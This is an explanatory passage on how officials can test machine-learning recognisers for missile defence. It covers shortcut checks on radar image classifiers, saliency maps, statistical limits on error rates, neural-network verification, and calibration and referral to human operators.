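The same control works on radar tracks, where the tester hides measurements instead of parts of an image. Suppose every missile in the trials of the invented air-defence radar approached from the west, because the test range is in that direction. The tester could train a program on only each object's bearing, the date and the name of the radar site. If this program finds most of the trial missiles, a good score from the real recogniser on the same tracks is weak evidence that it can recognise a missile. The developer should then collect tracks of missiles and aircraft from the same directions on the same days.

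### What the finished recogniser uses

Retraining shows that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not how much of that information the recogniser awaiting approval uses. To find that out, the tester has to hide parts of the test images from the recogniser without retraining it.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues did this in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* with a network that scored 98% on MSTAR. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, and blackened these regions in every combination. The shadow is the dark area behind the vehicle that the radar beam cannot reach, and a recogniser can legitimately use it because it depends on the vehicle's height and shape.

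| Visible regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| vehicle, shadow and background | 98% |
| vehicle and background | 65% |
| vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| shadow and background | 27% |
| vehicle only | 34% |
| background only | 23% |
| shadow only | 16% |

With only the vehicle visible, this network was right 34% of the time, whereas Shaya's retrained network scored 98.5% on the square around the vehicle. The networks and masks differed, but much of the gap probably arises because this network was not retrained and had never seen a mostly black image. When a region is hidden without retraining, a drop in accuracy can therefore reflect both the lost information and the image's unfamiliar appearance. Retraining avoids that problem but tests a different network, so a tester should run the test both with and without retraining.

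### Dividing the credit between regions

Hiding the vehicle lowered the network's performance by 71 points, hiding the background lowered it by 65 and hiding the shadow lowered it by 33. These losses add up to 169 points, far more than the network could lose in total, because it uses the regions in combination. The table therefore does not directly give each region's share of the performance.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, solves this problem of double counting. Let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, let |S| be the number of regions in that set and let n be the total number of regions. The Shapley value of region i is

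φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 (0! counts as 1). In words, the tester starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions one at a time, in every possible order. The region's value is the average amount by which the score changes when that region appears.

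With three regions there are six orders. Belloni and colleagues do not list a score for a completely black image, so assume 10%, the accuracy of guessing. The vehicle appears first in two orders and raises accuracy from 10% to 34%, a gain of 24 points. It appears once just after the shadow, for a gain of 17, and once just after the background, for a gain of 42. In the other two orders it appears last, for a gain of 71. Its value is

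(2 × 24 + 17 + 42 + 2 × 71) ÷ 6 = 41.5 points.

The same calculation gives 33 points for the background and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 88 points, the full rise from 10% to 98%. The background therefore supplied 37.5% (33/88) of the network's improvement over guessing.

This figure is in line with an independent measurement in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper calculated Shapley values for eight networks on MSTAR, using each network's score for the correct class instead of its accuracy. Hidden regions were filled with random noise because a black area could be mistaken for a radar shadow. The background supplied between 27% and 50% of the measured contribution, in networks with test accuracies of 93% to 98%.

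Test accuracy did not indicate which networks used the background most. One network scored 97.2% with a background share of 27%, while another scored 98.2% with a share of 50%. An official choosing between them by test accuracy would have picked the one that relied more on the ground around the vehicle.

Li and colleagues also examined why the networks use the background. In MSTAR, the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground differs between vehicle types in nearly the same way in the training and test images. When they randomly varied the background's brightness to break this link, the background's share fell. The larger networks still made considerable use of the background, apparently by recognising the ground's texture. After removing one shortcut, a developer should therefore expect the network to rely on another.

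A share of 37.5% does not mean that accuracy will fall by 37.5% in a new place, because the background there might be merely useless or might mislead the network, as it did in Shaya's new scenes. The share also depends on what the tester puts in place of a hidden region. It is most useful for comparing recognisers on the same images with the same filling.

### What saliency maps show

A saliency map colours each part of an image according to its influence on the network's answer. Belloni and colleagues made such maps by moving a black square, 11 pixels wide, across aligned images of each vehicle type and recording how often the network was still right. The important parts were often the turrets of tanks and the surfaces facing the radar, which makes physical sense because those surfaces return strong echoes. For two types of armoured vehicle, however, covering the vehicle reduced accuracy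 less than covering its surroundings.

For a truck in the same set, the map showed no important parts. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may have had several features to use, each sufficient on its own, so covering one at a time changed nothing. A network can therefore depend strongly on features that the map does not mark as important.

Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses values from inside the network. The later layers of an image network produce many grids of numbers, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly each grid affects the score for a chosen class, adds the grids together weighted by those strengths, and sets any negative totals to zero. The result is a map of where the evidence for that class lies in the image.

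Two studies that used Grad-CAM on MSTAR differed on whether the network relied on the background. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing found in 2018 that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports that another network relied only on the target. Both may be right, since the networks were different. An official cannot treat a map showing that one network relies on the target as evidence that another does, even if both were trained on the same images.

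### How the maps can mislead

A map can only highlight things that are in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a coloured patch in training images, after which the network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause, which was the patch's absence. The researchers found the patch by tracing the mistake back to the training images, and the regions within them, that had influenced it most. Similarly, if every missile in a set of trials carried a test transmitter that altered its radar echo, the recogniser could learn to rely on that alteration and miss an enemy missile without it, and a map of the missed missile would not show why.

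Maps also work poorly when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted hospital tags, stripes or blurred backgrounds in training images so that they knew which networks relied on a shortcut. The maps could reveal a visible shortcut, such as a tag, to someone who already suspected it. They were much less useful for a blurred background, and they sometimes wrongly suggested that a sound network relied on a shortcut. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations tested helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts.

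*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare explanations. Even if that is right, a tester would have to show that the chosen method works on the network being tested. Adebayo and colleagues used a more direct test to establish which networks had a shortcut. They added the planted feature to images that lacked it and counted how many answers changed to the class associated with it. They treated a network as relying on the feature if more than 85% changed, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. A tester who suspects a particular shortcut in a missile recogniser can do the same without any map.

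A saliency map can also look sensible when the network's answer is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on two networks they had trained on chest X-rays from one US hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per network, at that hospital and at sites elsewhere in the US and in Vietnam, and measured how far each map concentrated on the chest. When a network wrongly reported a disease, its map was usually about as plausible as when it was right.

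Adding this measure to the network's own confidence barely improved the detection of errors, by at most 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one of the networks, the relation reversed between sites. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps accompanied wrong answers slightly more often after the researchers adjusted for confidence, while in Vietnam they accompanied right answers more often. Chest X-rays are very different from missiles, but the result is a strong reason not to let an air-defence crew treat a map centred on the object as confirmation.

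Chapagai and colleagues also replaced some of the networks' learned weights with random ones and found that the maps changed completely. This common check tests whether a map depends on what the network learned. Both networks passed it, but their maps still failed to identify errors.

No tester can look through thousands of saliency maps, so researchers have tried combining them. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add up the influence of named parts, such as eyes or background, over many images. For a launcher recogniser, the parts could be the vehicle, its shadow, the road and the trees. Testers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept such as "turret" in the network's internal values. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often achieve high accuracy by relying on features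 that merely occur alongside the concept, so the tester has to check the probe for shortcuts too.

### Extracting rules from a network

Rule extraction aims to replace the weights with rules a specialist can read. A tester could feed 10,000 tracks to the invented air-defence recogniser, record its answers and train a decision tree to imitate them. If the tree's first branch is "altitude below 100 metres", the tester has good reason to test the recogniser on missiles that fly above that height.

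The tree is only a model of the recogniser, so Rudin's objection to such stand-ins applies to it. When missiles are rare, high overall agreement between the two is as uninformative as high accuracy. The recogniser raises about 110 alarms in the peacetime example, so a tree that classified every object as "not a missile" would agree with it 98.9% of the time and explain nothing. The tester should measure agreement separately for the objects that the recogniser classifies as missiles, then check each important branch by changing the feature it tests. If the recogniser's output is the same at 90 and 110 metres, with everything else equal, the tree's branch at 100 metres is probably wrong.

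For radar images, where rules about single pixels would be useless, *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) converts a network's internal features into scattering centres, which are simple physical models of the points and surfaces that return strong echoes. Each centre has a weight, and the weighted sum gives the prediction. The paper reports accurate recognition on four benchmark datasets. An analyst could ask whether a heavily weighted centre corresponds to a launch tube or a nearby fence. Because this explanation refers to physical objects, it is easier to dispute than a patch of colour on a map. The analyst would still have to remove the launch tube's echo from some images to confirm that the prediction depends on the tube.

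### What a passed check permits

If a network fails the control by identifying most objects even when they are hidden, the official has no reason to credit a high score on those images to recognition of the objects. The official can ask for images of launchers and trucks at the same sites, so that the surroundings don't reveal which is which, or limit approval to places where tests have shown that the recogniser works.

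The developer can also try to correct the network. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods and found that those based on explanations generally worked better. The most consistent one creates images with small changes that would alter the network's answer and adds them to the training data. However, most of the methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and an automatic tool for finding these images worked poorly when exceptions to the shortcut were rare. There were also too few exceptions to check whether a correction had worked. A missile programme could easily have the same problem, with hundreds of images from its own test range and only a handful from anywhere else.

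Passing a control justifies a much narrower conclusion. If hiding the object reduces accuracy to guessing, the official can rule out the visible background in those images as the source of the score. A shortcut may still lie within the object's outline, like the test transmitter, or in a combination of features that nobody thought to hide. Even a recogniser that uses only the object may rely on something an enemy can easily change, such as a missile's altitude. Passing any number of controls does not prove that the recogniser relies on the right features, because each control excludes only the wrong basis it was designed to detect.

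The conclusion also applies only to the version tested. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) removed small pieces of images one at a time and found that networks with the same design could differ substantially in their use of shortcuts, depending on their training. If a developer retrains a recogniser to deal with a new decoy, the tester should repeat the controls even if accuracy has not changed.

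## How much testing an error limit requires, and what proof can add

Checks on what a recogniser relies on do not measure how often it is wrong. The simplest evidence that its error rate is below the limit is a run of trials without a single error. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the recogniser gets each one right with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

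(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without an error, the tester can claim an error rate of at most 1%. Showing that a system meets the invented example's false-alarm limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless objects without a false alarm. A single radar would need more than three years to track that many at the 1988 rate near the Gulf of 1,775 airliners a week, although several radars could record at once.

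The 95% means that a recogniser with an error rate above 1% would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that a recogniser which passes is good enough, but that chance also depends on how good the recogniser was likely to be before the test.

A limit on misses needs fewer trials, but each trial requires a missile. The invented example contains only 10 missiles. If the recogniser detects all 10, the equation gives an upper bound of 26% on its miss rate (3/n is too rough for so few trials). Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 missile flights with no misses.

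### When the recogniser makes an error

If the recogniser makes one error in n trials, the tester looks for the error rate at which one error or none would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n. A single error in 300 trials therefore raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester would have needed 474 trials with only one error to support a bound of 1%.

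| Errors observed | Upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 474 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051 | 1,051,000 |

The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. Suppose a tester plans 300 trials, sees one error and extends the test to 474. A recogniser with an error rate of exactly 1% can then pass with either no errors in 300 trials or one in 474, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.5%.

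A test that allows no errors also often fails good recognisers. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the test instead uses 1,051 trials and allows five errors, that recogniser's chance of passing rises to 57%, while one at the 1% limit still has only a 5% chance. When trials are cheap, as they are for ordinary air traffic, the longer test is clearly better. When each trial uses up a target missile, the developer may need a recogniser with an error rate far below the limit to have a reasonable chance of passing.

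### Thousands of images from a few flights

All these figures assume independent trials, but errors on near-duplicate images from one flight tend to occur together.

Statisticians describe this with a within-flight correlation. A value of 0 means that an error on one image makes an error on another no more likely. A value of 1 means that the recogniser gets either every image of a flight right or every image wrong. With N images in total, m from each flight and a correlation of r, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

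N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r].

Suppose a developer reports no errors on 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 flights. If the images were independent, this result would support an error limit of 0.1%. But with a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same flight, they are equivalent to 3,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 59, independent trials, which support a limit of only 5%.

Taking more images of the same flights would barely help. At this correlation, 30 flights with ten images each are equivalent to 55 independent trials, and no number of images could raise that above 60. To reach the equivalent of 300 trials, the developer would need about 152 flights.

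The formula is an approximation here, because statisticians derived it for the precision of an average. A larger problem is that a test without errors gives no information about the correlation, because there are no errors to cluster. The tester can take a value from earlier tests of similar recognisers. A more cautious tester would assume a correlation of 1 and count each flight as a single observation, in which case 30 flights without errors support an error limit of about 10%.

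False-alarm tests have the same problem on a larger scale. An airline may send the same type of aircraft along the same route every day, so 300,000 recorded tracks might represent only a few hundred distinct situations.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some failure limits are too low to confirm by testing in any realistic amount of time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight, a typical requirement for aircraft control. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years to appear.

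They also examined whether the rate at which repairs improve a program can be used to predict its reliability. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and just finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, they had run it for 70 times that average. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. A repair can also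 introduce a new fault, which is a particular concern with a neural network because retraining can change every weight. A tester who treats the retrained network as a new recogniser has to start the count again.

The invented limit of 1 in 100,000 is modest by these standards. If the radar tracked its 10,000 objects in a day, that limit would allow a false alarm every ten days, or about 0.004 per hour. Butler and Finelli class any failure rate above 0.001 per hour as low reliability. An official who wanted an early-warning system to give no more than one false report of a nuclear attack in 1,000 years would need to see about 3,000 years of operation without one.

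Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use. If a system receives one input a month but a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the aircraft requirement falls from over a million years to 16 days. A computer can also run a missile recogniser on stored tracks far faster than objects appear in the sky, but the calculation assumes a supply of fresh inputs with known right answers, which missile testers don't have.

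Standards bodies have accepted much of this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Counting what was already known

One reply is that a tester rarely starts from complete ignorance. Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining what someone believed before a test with the result, and Littlewood and Strigini used it to calculate how much earlier knowledge an extreme claim needs. In the simplest version of their formula, earlier knowledge counts as b hours of failure-free running. After a further t₀ hours without failure, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing is

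(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t).

The quantity b expresses the tester's earlier knowledge as an equivalent number of hours of failure-free testing. With no earlier knowledge, b is zero, and a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test, b must be 999,000, which means the tester must have thought the chance was almost even before the test began.

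Such a belief needs its own evidence. A developer's record can provide some, but less than people tend to assume. If a company's last ten recognisers all met their limits, and the official knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet its limit is 11/12, or about 92%, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for this case. Even that figure holds only if the new recogniser is typical of the series.

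Bayesian arguments are more useful for moderate limits. Suppose an older version of the invented recogniser classified 270,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm, and a retrained version has done the same for 30,000. If the official gives the old tracks full weight, the total is 300,000 trials, and the new version just meets the limit of 1 in 100,000. If the official counts each old track as a tenth of a trial, the total is 57,000, which supports a limit of only about 1 in 19,000. Approval then depends on how similar the two versions are. The official should ask for the result at several weights, and for a technical reason to prefer one of them.

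### A second recogniser as a backup

Engineers can also try to reach a low error rate by combining two recognisers that are each only moderately good. Suppose a radar recogniser and an infrared recogniser each miss 1 in 100 missiles, and the system raises an alarm if either one reports a missile. If their errors were independent, the system would miss only 1 in 10,000.

Errors are rarely independent, because some cases are hard for every recogniser. Suppose that 1% of missiles are hard, perhaps because they fly behind hills in heavy rain, and that each of two recognisers misses half of these. Each also misses about 0.5% of the easy missiles, so its overall miss rate is still about 1%. If a quarter of the hard missiles are missed by both, the system's miss rate is about 0.25%, or 1 in 400. That is a quarter of a single recogniser's miss rate, but 25 times what it would be if the errors were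 independent.

Experiments with ordinary software have found that separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs and failed together often enough for the experimenters to reject independence with 99% confidence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still see clear evidence that using separately designed versions gives some improvement over using one.

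A tester cannot show that the two recognisers fail independently by running them for a while and seeing no joint failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who concluded that the programs were independent would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. The tester has to measure the joint error rate directly, which takes as many trials as testing a single recogniser to the same limit.

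There is more reason to expect independent errors from two different sensors than from two networks trained on the same radar data, because rain and viewing angle affect radar and infrared differently. An enemy can still design a missile or decoy to defeat both. Requiring both recognisers to report a missile before the crew may fire makes false alarms rarer but, if their errors are independent, raises the miss rate to almost 2%.

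British nuclear regulators took a simpler approach. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which nobody could claim, whatever the evidence, that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed higher reliability had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

### How a simulation earns its place

Simulation can supply as many missile flights as a tester wants, but its results are useful only if the simulated flights are realistic enough. The US military addresses this in three stages. Developers first verify the simulation by checking that the program correctly implements its written model. Engineers then validate it by comparing its output with real measurements. Finally, an official accredits it, accepting it for a stated purpose.

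Validation often involves replaying a real test. Defense Daily describes a ground test in which the US Missile Defense Agency reconstructed an earlier flight test, FTX-03, to help validate its simulations. More recently, the agency said in *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* that it would use that flight to validate simulations of the radar.

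A simulation can be suitable for one purpose and unsuitable for another. One that accurately reproduces a missile's path may be good enough for testing an interceptor's guidance, but not for testing a recogniser that relies on small fluctuations in the radar echo, unless it reproduces those too. An official should therefore ask whether the engineers validated the simulation of the features that the recogniser uses.

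The number of live trials also limits how much a simulation can prove. Suppose a recogniser makes no errors in 300,000 simulated flights, which supports an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000 inside the simulation. Suppose also that engineers have checked the simulation against 30 live flights, and it correctly predicted the recogniser's answer each time. By the same calculation as before, they can claim with 95% confidence only that it predicts wrongly on at most about 10% of real flights, and another million simulated flights would not lower that limit.

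### How few live tests there are

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) lists 22 missile-defence test events between October 2024 and September 2025 in its chapter *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. Crews fired live interceptors in only three of them. Most of the others were cyber tests, simulation runs, ground tests that fed simulated signals to real equipment, and flights in which sensors tracked a target but no one fired at it.

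One entry directly concerns recognition. In April and May 2025, the Space Force used modelling and simulation to test an early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska, after installing an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification. The public chapter gives no result for the upgrade and does not mention whether it uses machine learning.

Two decades of missile defense tests also provide only a small sample. According to the Missile Defense Agency, 92 of 112 attempts to hit a target by direct collision succeeded between 2001 and December 2021. For the system that defends the US against long-range missiles, 12 of 19 attempts had succeeded since 1999. Even if those 19 attempts were independent trials of one unchanging system, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate was at least about 42%. Under the same assumptions and at the same confidence level, 112 successes in 112 attempts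 would not rule out a failure rate of up to 2.6%. These tests also cover the whole chain from sensor to collision, so a hit does not show how reliably the system can pick out a warhead.

The agency has repeatedly flown fewer tests than it planned. GAO's *Missile Defense*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the agency completed two of seven planned flight tests in the 2019 fiscal year, and about a third of those planned each year from 2010 to 2019. In 2022, it completed six of nine, according to GAO. DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics among the constraints on live testing.

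Small samples have already prevented firm conclusions about hardware. In its chapter for the 2024 fiscal year, DOT&E wrote that two versions of the SM-3 interceptor met their reliability requirements, but that there had been too few live firings to establish this with statistical confidence. The interceptor for THAAD, another US missile-defence system, last had a flight test in 2019 and was not due for another until 2027, while THAAD's software was still being updated.

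Simulations have not filled the gap. DOT&E reported in the same chapter that officials had accredited over 90% of the models of sensors and other parts of the defence used in ground tests, but not the newer models of enemy missiles. Those models matter most for testing a recogniser. DOT&E also rejected a three-day simulated air battle as an assessment of a new Patriot radar because nobody had accredited the simulation. A year later, DOT&E found that the rate of accreditation had increased but significant gaps remained, including the lack of an accredited model of Patriot. The Missile Defense Agency had also stopped funding a simulation of the entire defence, which DOT&E says is needed to fully assess the defence's effectiveness.

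Recent wars have involved far more missiles than the test programme has. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's director, told Congress in a 2026 written statement that Iran's attack of 13 April 2024 involved more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 attack drones and 30 cruise missiles. Iran fired more than 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October that year, and attacked again in 2025 and 2026. DOT&E considers the agency's analysis of such attacks highly valuable.

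But missiles in one raid, like images from one flight, resemble each other because they are often of the same few types, come from the same direction and arrive within hours of each other. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, a raid of 200 missiles provides about as much information as 18 independent trials. Testers also need access to the data. DOT&E says it has no access to the US Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance, although Ukraine has used the system extensively against Russian attacks.

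### What a verifier can prove

A trial covers one input, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. Researchers most often try to prove that a neural network has local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer.

Let f_c(x) be the network's score for class c when the input is x, and suppose the network assigns x to class c. Let x_i be the i-th measurement in the input and ε_i the largest change allowed in it. The network is robust at x if

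f_c(x′) > f_j(x′)

for every other class j and every input x′ such that |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε_i for all i. For the invented cruise missile, the tolerances might allow any altitude from 50 to 70 metres and any speed from 235 to 245 metres per second. The property then holds only if "missile" gets the highest score for every combination in those ranges.

Since it cannot try every combination of input values, a program called a verifier starts from the input ranges and calculates lower and upper bounds on the value each unit in the first layer could produce. It then does the same for each later layer. If the missile score is above the others even in the worst case, the property is true. If not, the property may still be true, with bounds too loose to prove it.

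An invented network has one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The missile score exceeds the airliner score by 1.5 minus the sum of the two units. Each unit can reach 1, so the simple bound on this lead is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the missile score is always higher. But the units can never both be 1, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit is 0. If x is negative, the first unit is 0. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the missile score is always higher and the property holds.

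Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided units could in principle produce 2^300 cases. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing tighter bounds. A run ends when the verifier proves the property, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time without an answer.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a sharp turn.

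In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used a verifier to check these networks, which have 300 hidden units each. They proved that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The verifier also found an input that violated a different property, which random testing could easily have missed.

Verification tools have since become much faster and easier to use. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now presents the check as one step in a worked example for users of its commercial software. The benchmark comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers that α,β-CROWN has won several times. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The organisers run the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams must fix their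 settings before they see the final problems.

The competition shows which verifier can settle the most questions within the time allowed, but it does not test whether the properties are the ones a user of the network needs. A proof also applies to a mathematical description of the network. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the description may not match the real product or its surroundings, and that the program producing the proof may contain errors. For a recogniser, the most serious mismatch is probably in the sensor. If the radar measures the altitude wrongly, a correct proof about the network's response to that altitude offers no protection.

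### No specification for "missile"

David Parnas, the critic of the US missile-defence programme, objected that proving a program correct requires a precise specification, and that nobody had one for missile defence. This objection applies only partly to ACAS Xu, because its designers could express "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of the network's inputs and could say which advice would be wrong in that situation.

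Nobody can do the same for "missile". A complete specification would have to state, for every possible set of measurements, whether it came from a missile. Anyone who could write that down would already have a perfect recogniser to use instead of the network. Parnas's objection therefore still rules out a proof that a recogniser detects all missiles, or that it never mistakes an airliner for one.

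Local robustness avoids the objection by taking the right answer from a labelled example and requiring the same answer for nearby inputs. This is a much weaker claim, because a recogniser that labels every object as a missile is robust everywhere. The proofs also cover very few of the possible inputs. If each proof allows four measurements to vary over 1% of their approved ranges, it covers one hundred-millionth of the possible combinations, and 300 such proofs cover three in a million. For images, the proofs usually limit how much the brightness of each pixel can change. Turning a vehicle by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than this limit, so the proof would not cover the turned vehicle.

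Partial specifications are more promising, at least for recognisers that use a few meaningful measurements. No airliner flies at 200 metres per second less than 100 metres above the sea, except perhaps in the last seconds before a crash. An engineer could therefore require that the recogniser never outputs "airliner" for any combination of an altitude from 30 to 100 metres, a speed from 200 to 300 metres per second, and an approved cross section and distance. If a verifier proves this, no enemy can get a missile labelled "airliner" by adjusting its altitude, speed or radar reflectors within those ranges. If the verifier finds an exception, the developer can correct the fault before anyone pays for a test flight.

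Such a proof can also reduce the number of live flights needed. If a verifier shows that the recogniser gives the same answer throughout that low-altitude region, the tester does not need separate flights at 40, 60 and 80 metres to check the network. A few flights are still needed to check the radar, because its measurements may get worse close to the sea.

The approach fails where the measurements are ambiguous. A cruise missile can produce the same four numbers as an airliner if it follows an airliner route and carries radar reflectors. Any required answer for those numbers would be wrong for one of the two, so the engineer would first have to add a measurement that distinguishes them.

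## When to refuse an answer, and what operators add

When a missile and an airliner produce the same measurements, a recogniser can avoid a wrong answer by giving none and referring the case to a person. This helps only if the recogniser can identify its doubtful answers and the person decides those cases better than the recogniser does, both of which a tester can measure.

### Choosing which objects to refer

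Suppose again that a false alarm costs 200 units and a miss costs 20. Let C_R be the cost of referring an object to a person, which includes the crew's time, the delay and the mistakes the person is likely to make. If p is the probability that the object is a missile, firing is cheaper than referring when

p > 1 − C_R / C_F,

and leaving the object alone is cheaper than referring when

p < C_R / C_M.

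If a referral costs 2 units, the system should treat objects as missiles above 0.99, leave them alone below 0.10 and refer everything in between. During a raid, when the crew is busy, a referral might cost 10 units, and the referral range narrows to 0.50 to 0.95. At a cost of about 18, the range disappears, leaving a single threshold of 0.91.

To test the referrals, the tester ranks the test objects by the recogniser's confidence and counts the errors among the low-confidence objects that would go to a person. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 errors on 10,000 objects and refers the 500 with the lowest confidence. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, about five of the errors would be among those 500. If 60 are, the recogniser is good at picking out the cases it gets wrong, although 40 errors still get through. The tester should count misses and false alarms separately, because a recogniser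 can refer hundreds of odd-looking aircraft while labelling missiles as airliners with high confidence.

Operators should then classify the same 500 objects, using their normal displays and taking no longer than they would have in real use. If they see only a symbol and the recogniser's label, they may do no better than the recogniser. Workload also matters, because 500 referrals a day is about one every three minutes.

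### Calibration

These thresholds need a trustworthy value of p. A recogniser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The tester can check this by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence, as in this invented test of 1,000 answers:

| Average stated confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
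|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 600 | 90% | 5 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each band. Here it is (100 × 2 + 300 × 5 + 600 × 5) ÷ 1,000 = 4.7 points. The average can look good even if the band that triggers firing is badly wrong, so an official should ask for the whole table. The highest bands are the hardest to check. An official would need about 3,000 answers given with 99.9% confidence, all of them correct, to confirm that such answers are right 99.9% of the time.

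Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing every class score by a constant, called the temperature, before converting the scores to percentages. They choose the constant that best fits labelled cases kept out of training. Dividing the invented cruise missile's scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in "missile" from 67% to 51% but doesn't change the answer.

A calibrated recogniser can be useless. In the invented example, one that gave every object a 0.1% chance of being a missile would be perfectly calibrated but never single out a missile. Calibration can also fail when conditions change, as it did in the US Air Force's missile test.

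### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, does not need a calibrated recogniser. It produces a list of classes that includes the right one with a chosen probability. For an error target of 1%, it works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside 999 objects of known class that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
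2. Each case gets a score equal to 1 minus the confidence that the recogniser gave to its true class. A missile for which the recogniser gave "missile" 67% has a score of 0.33.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest as the cut-off, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.
4. For a new object, the program calculates the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and lists every class whose score does not exceed the cut-off.
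5. If the list contains exactly one class, the system reports it. Otherwise, the object goes to a person.

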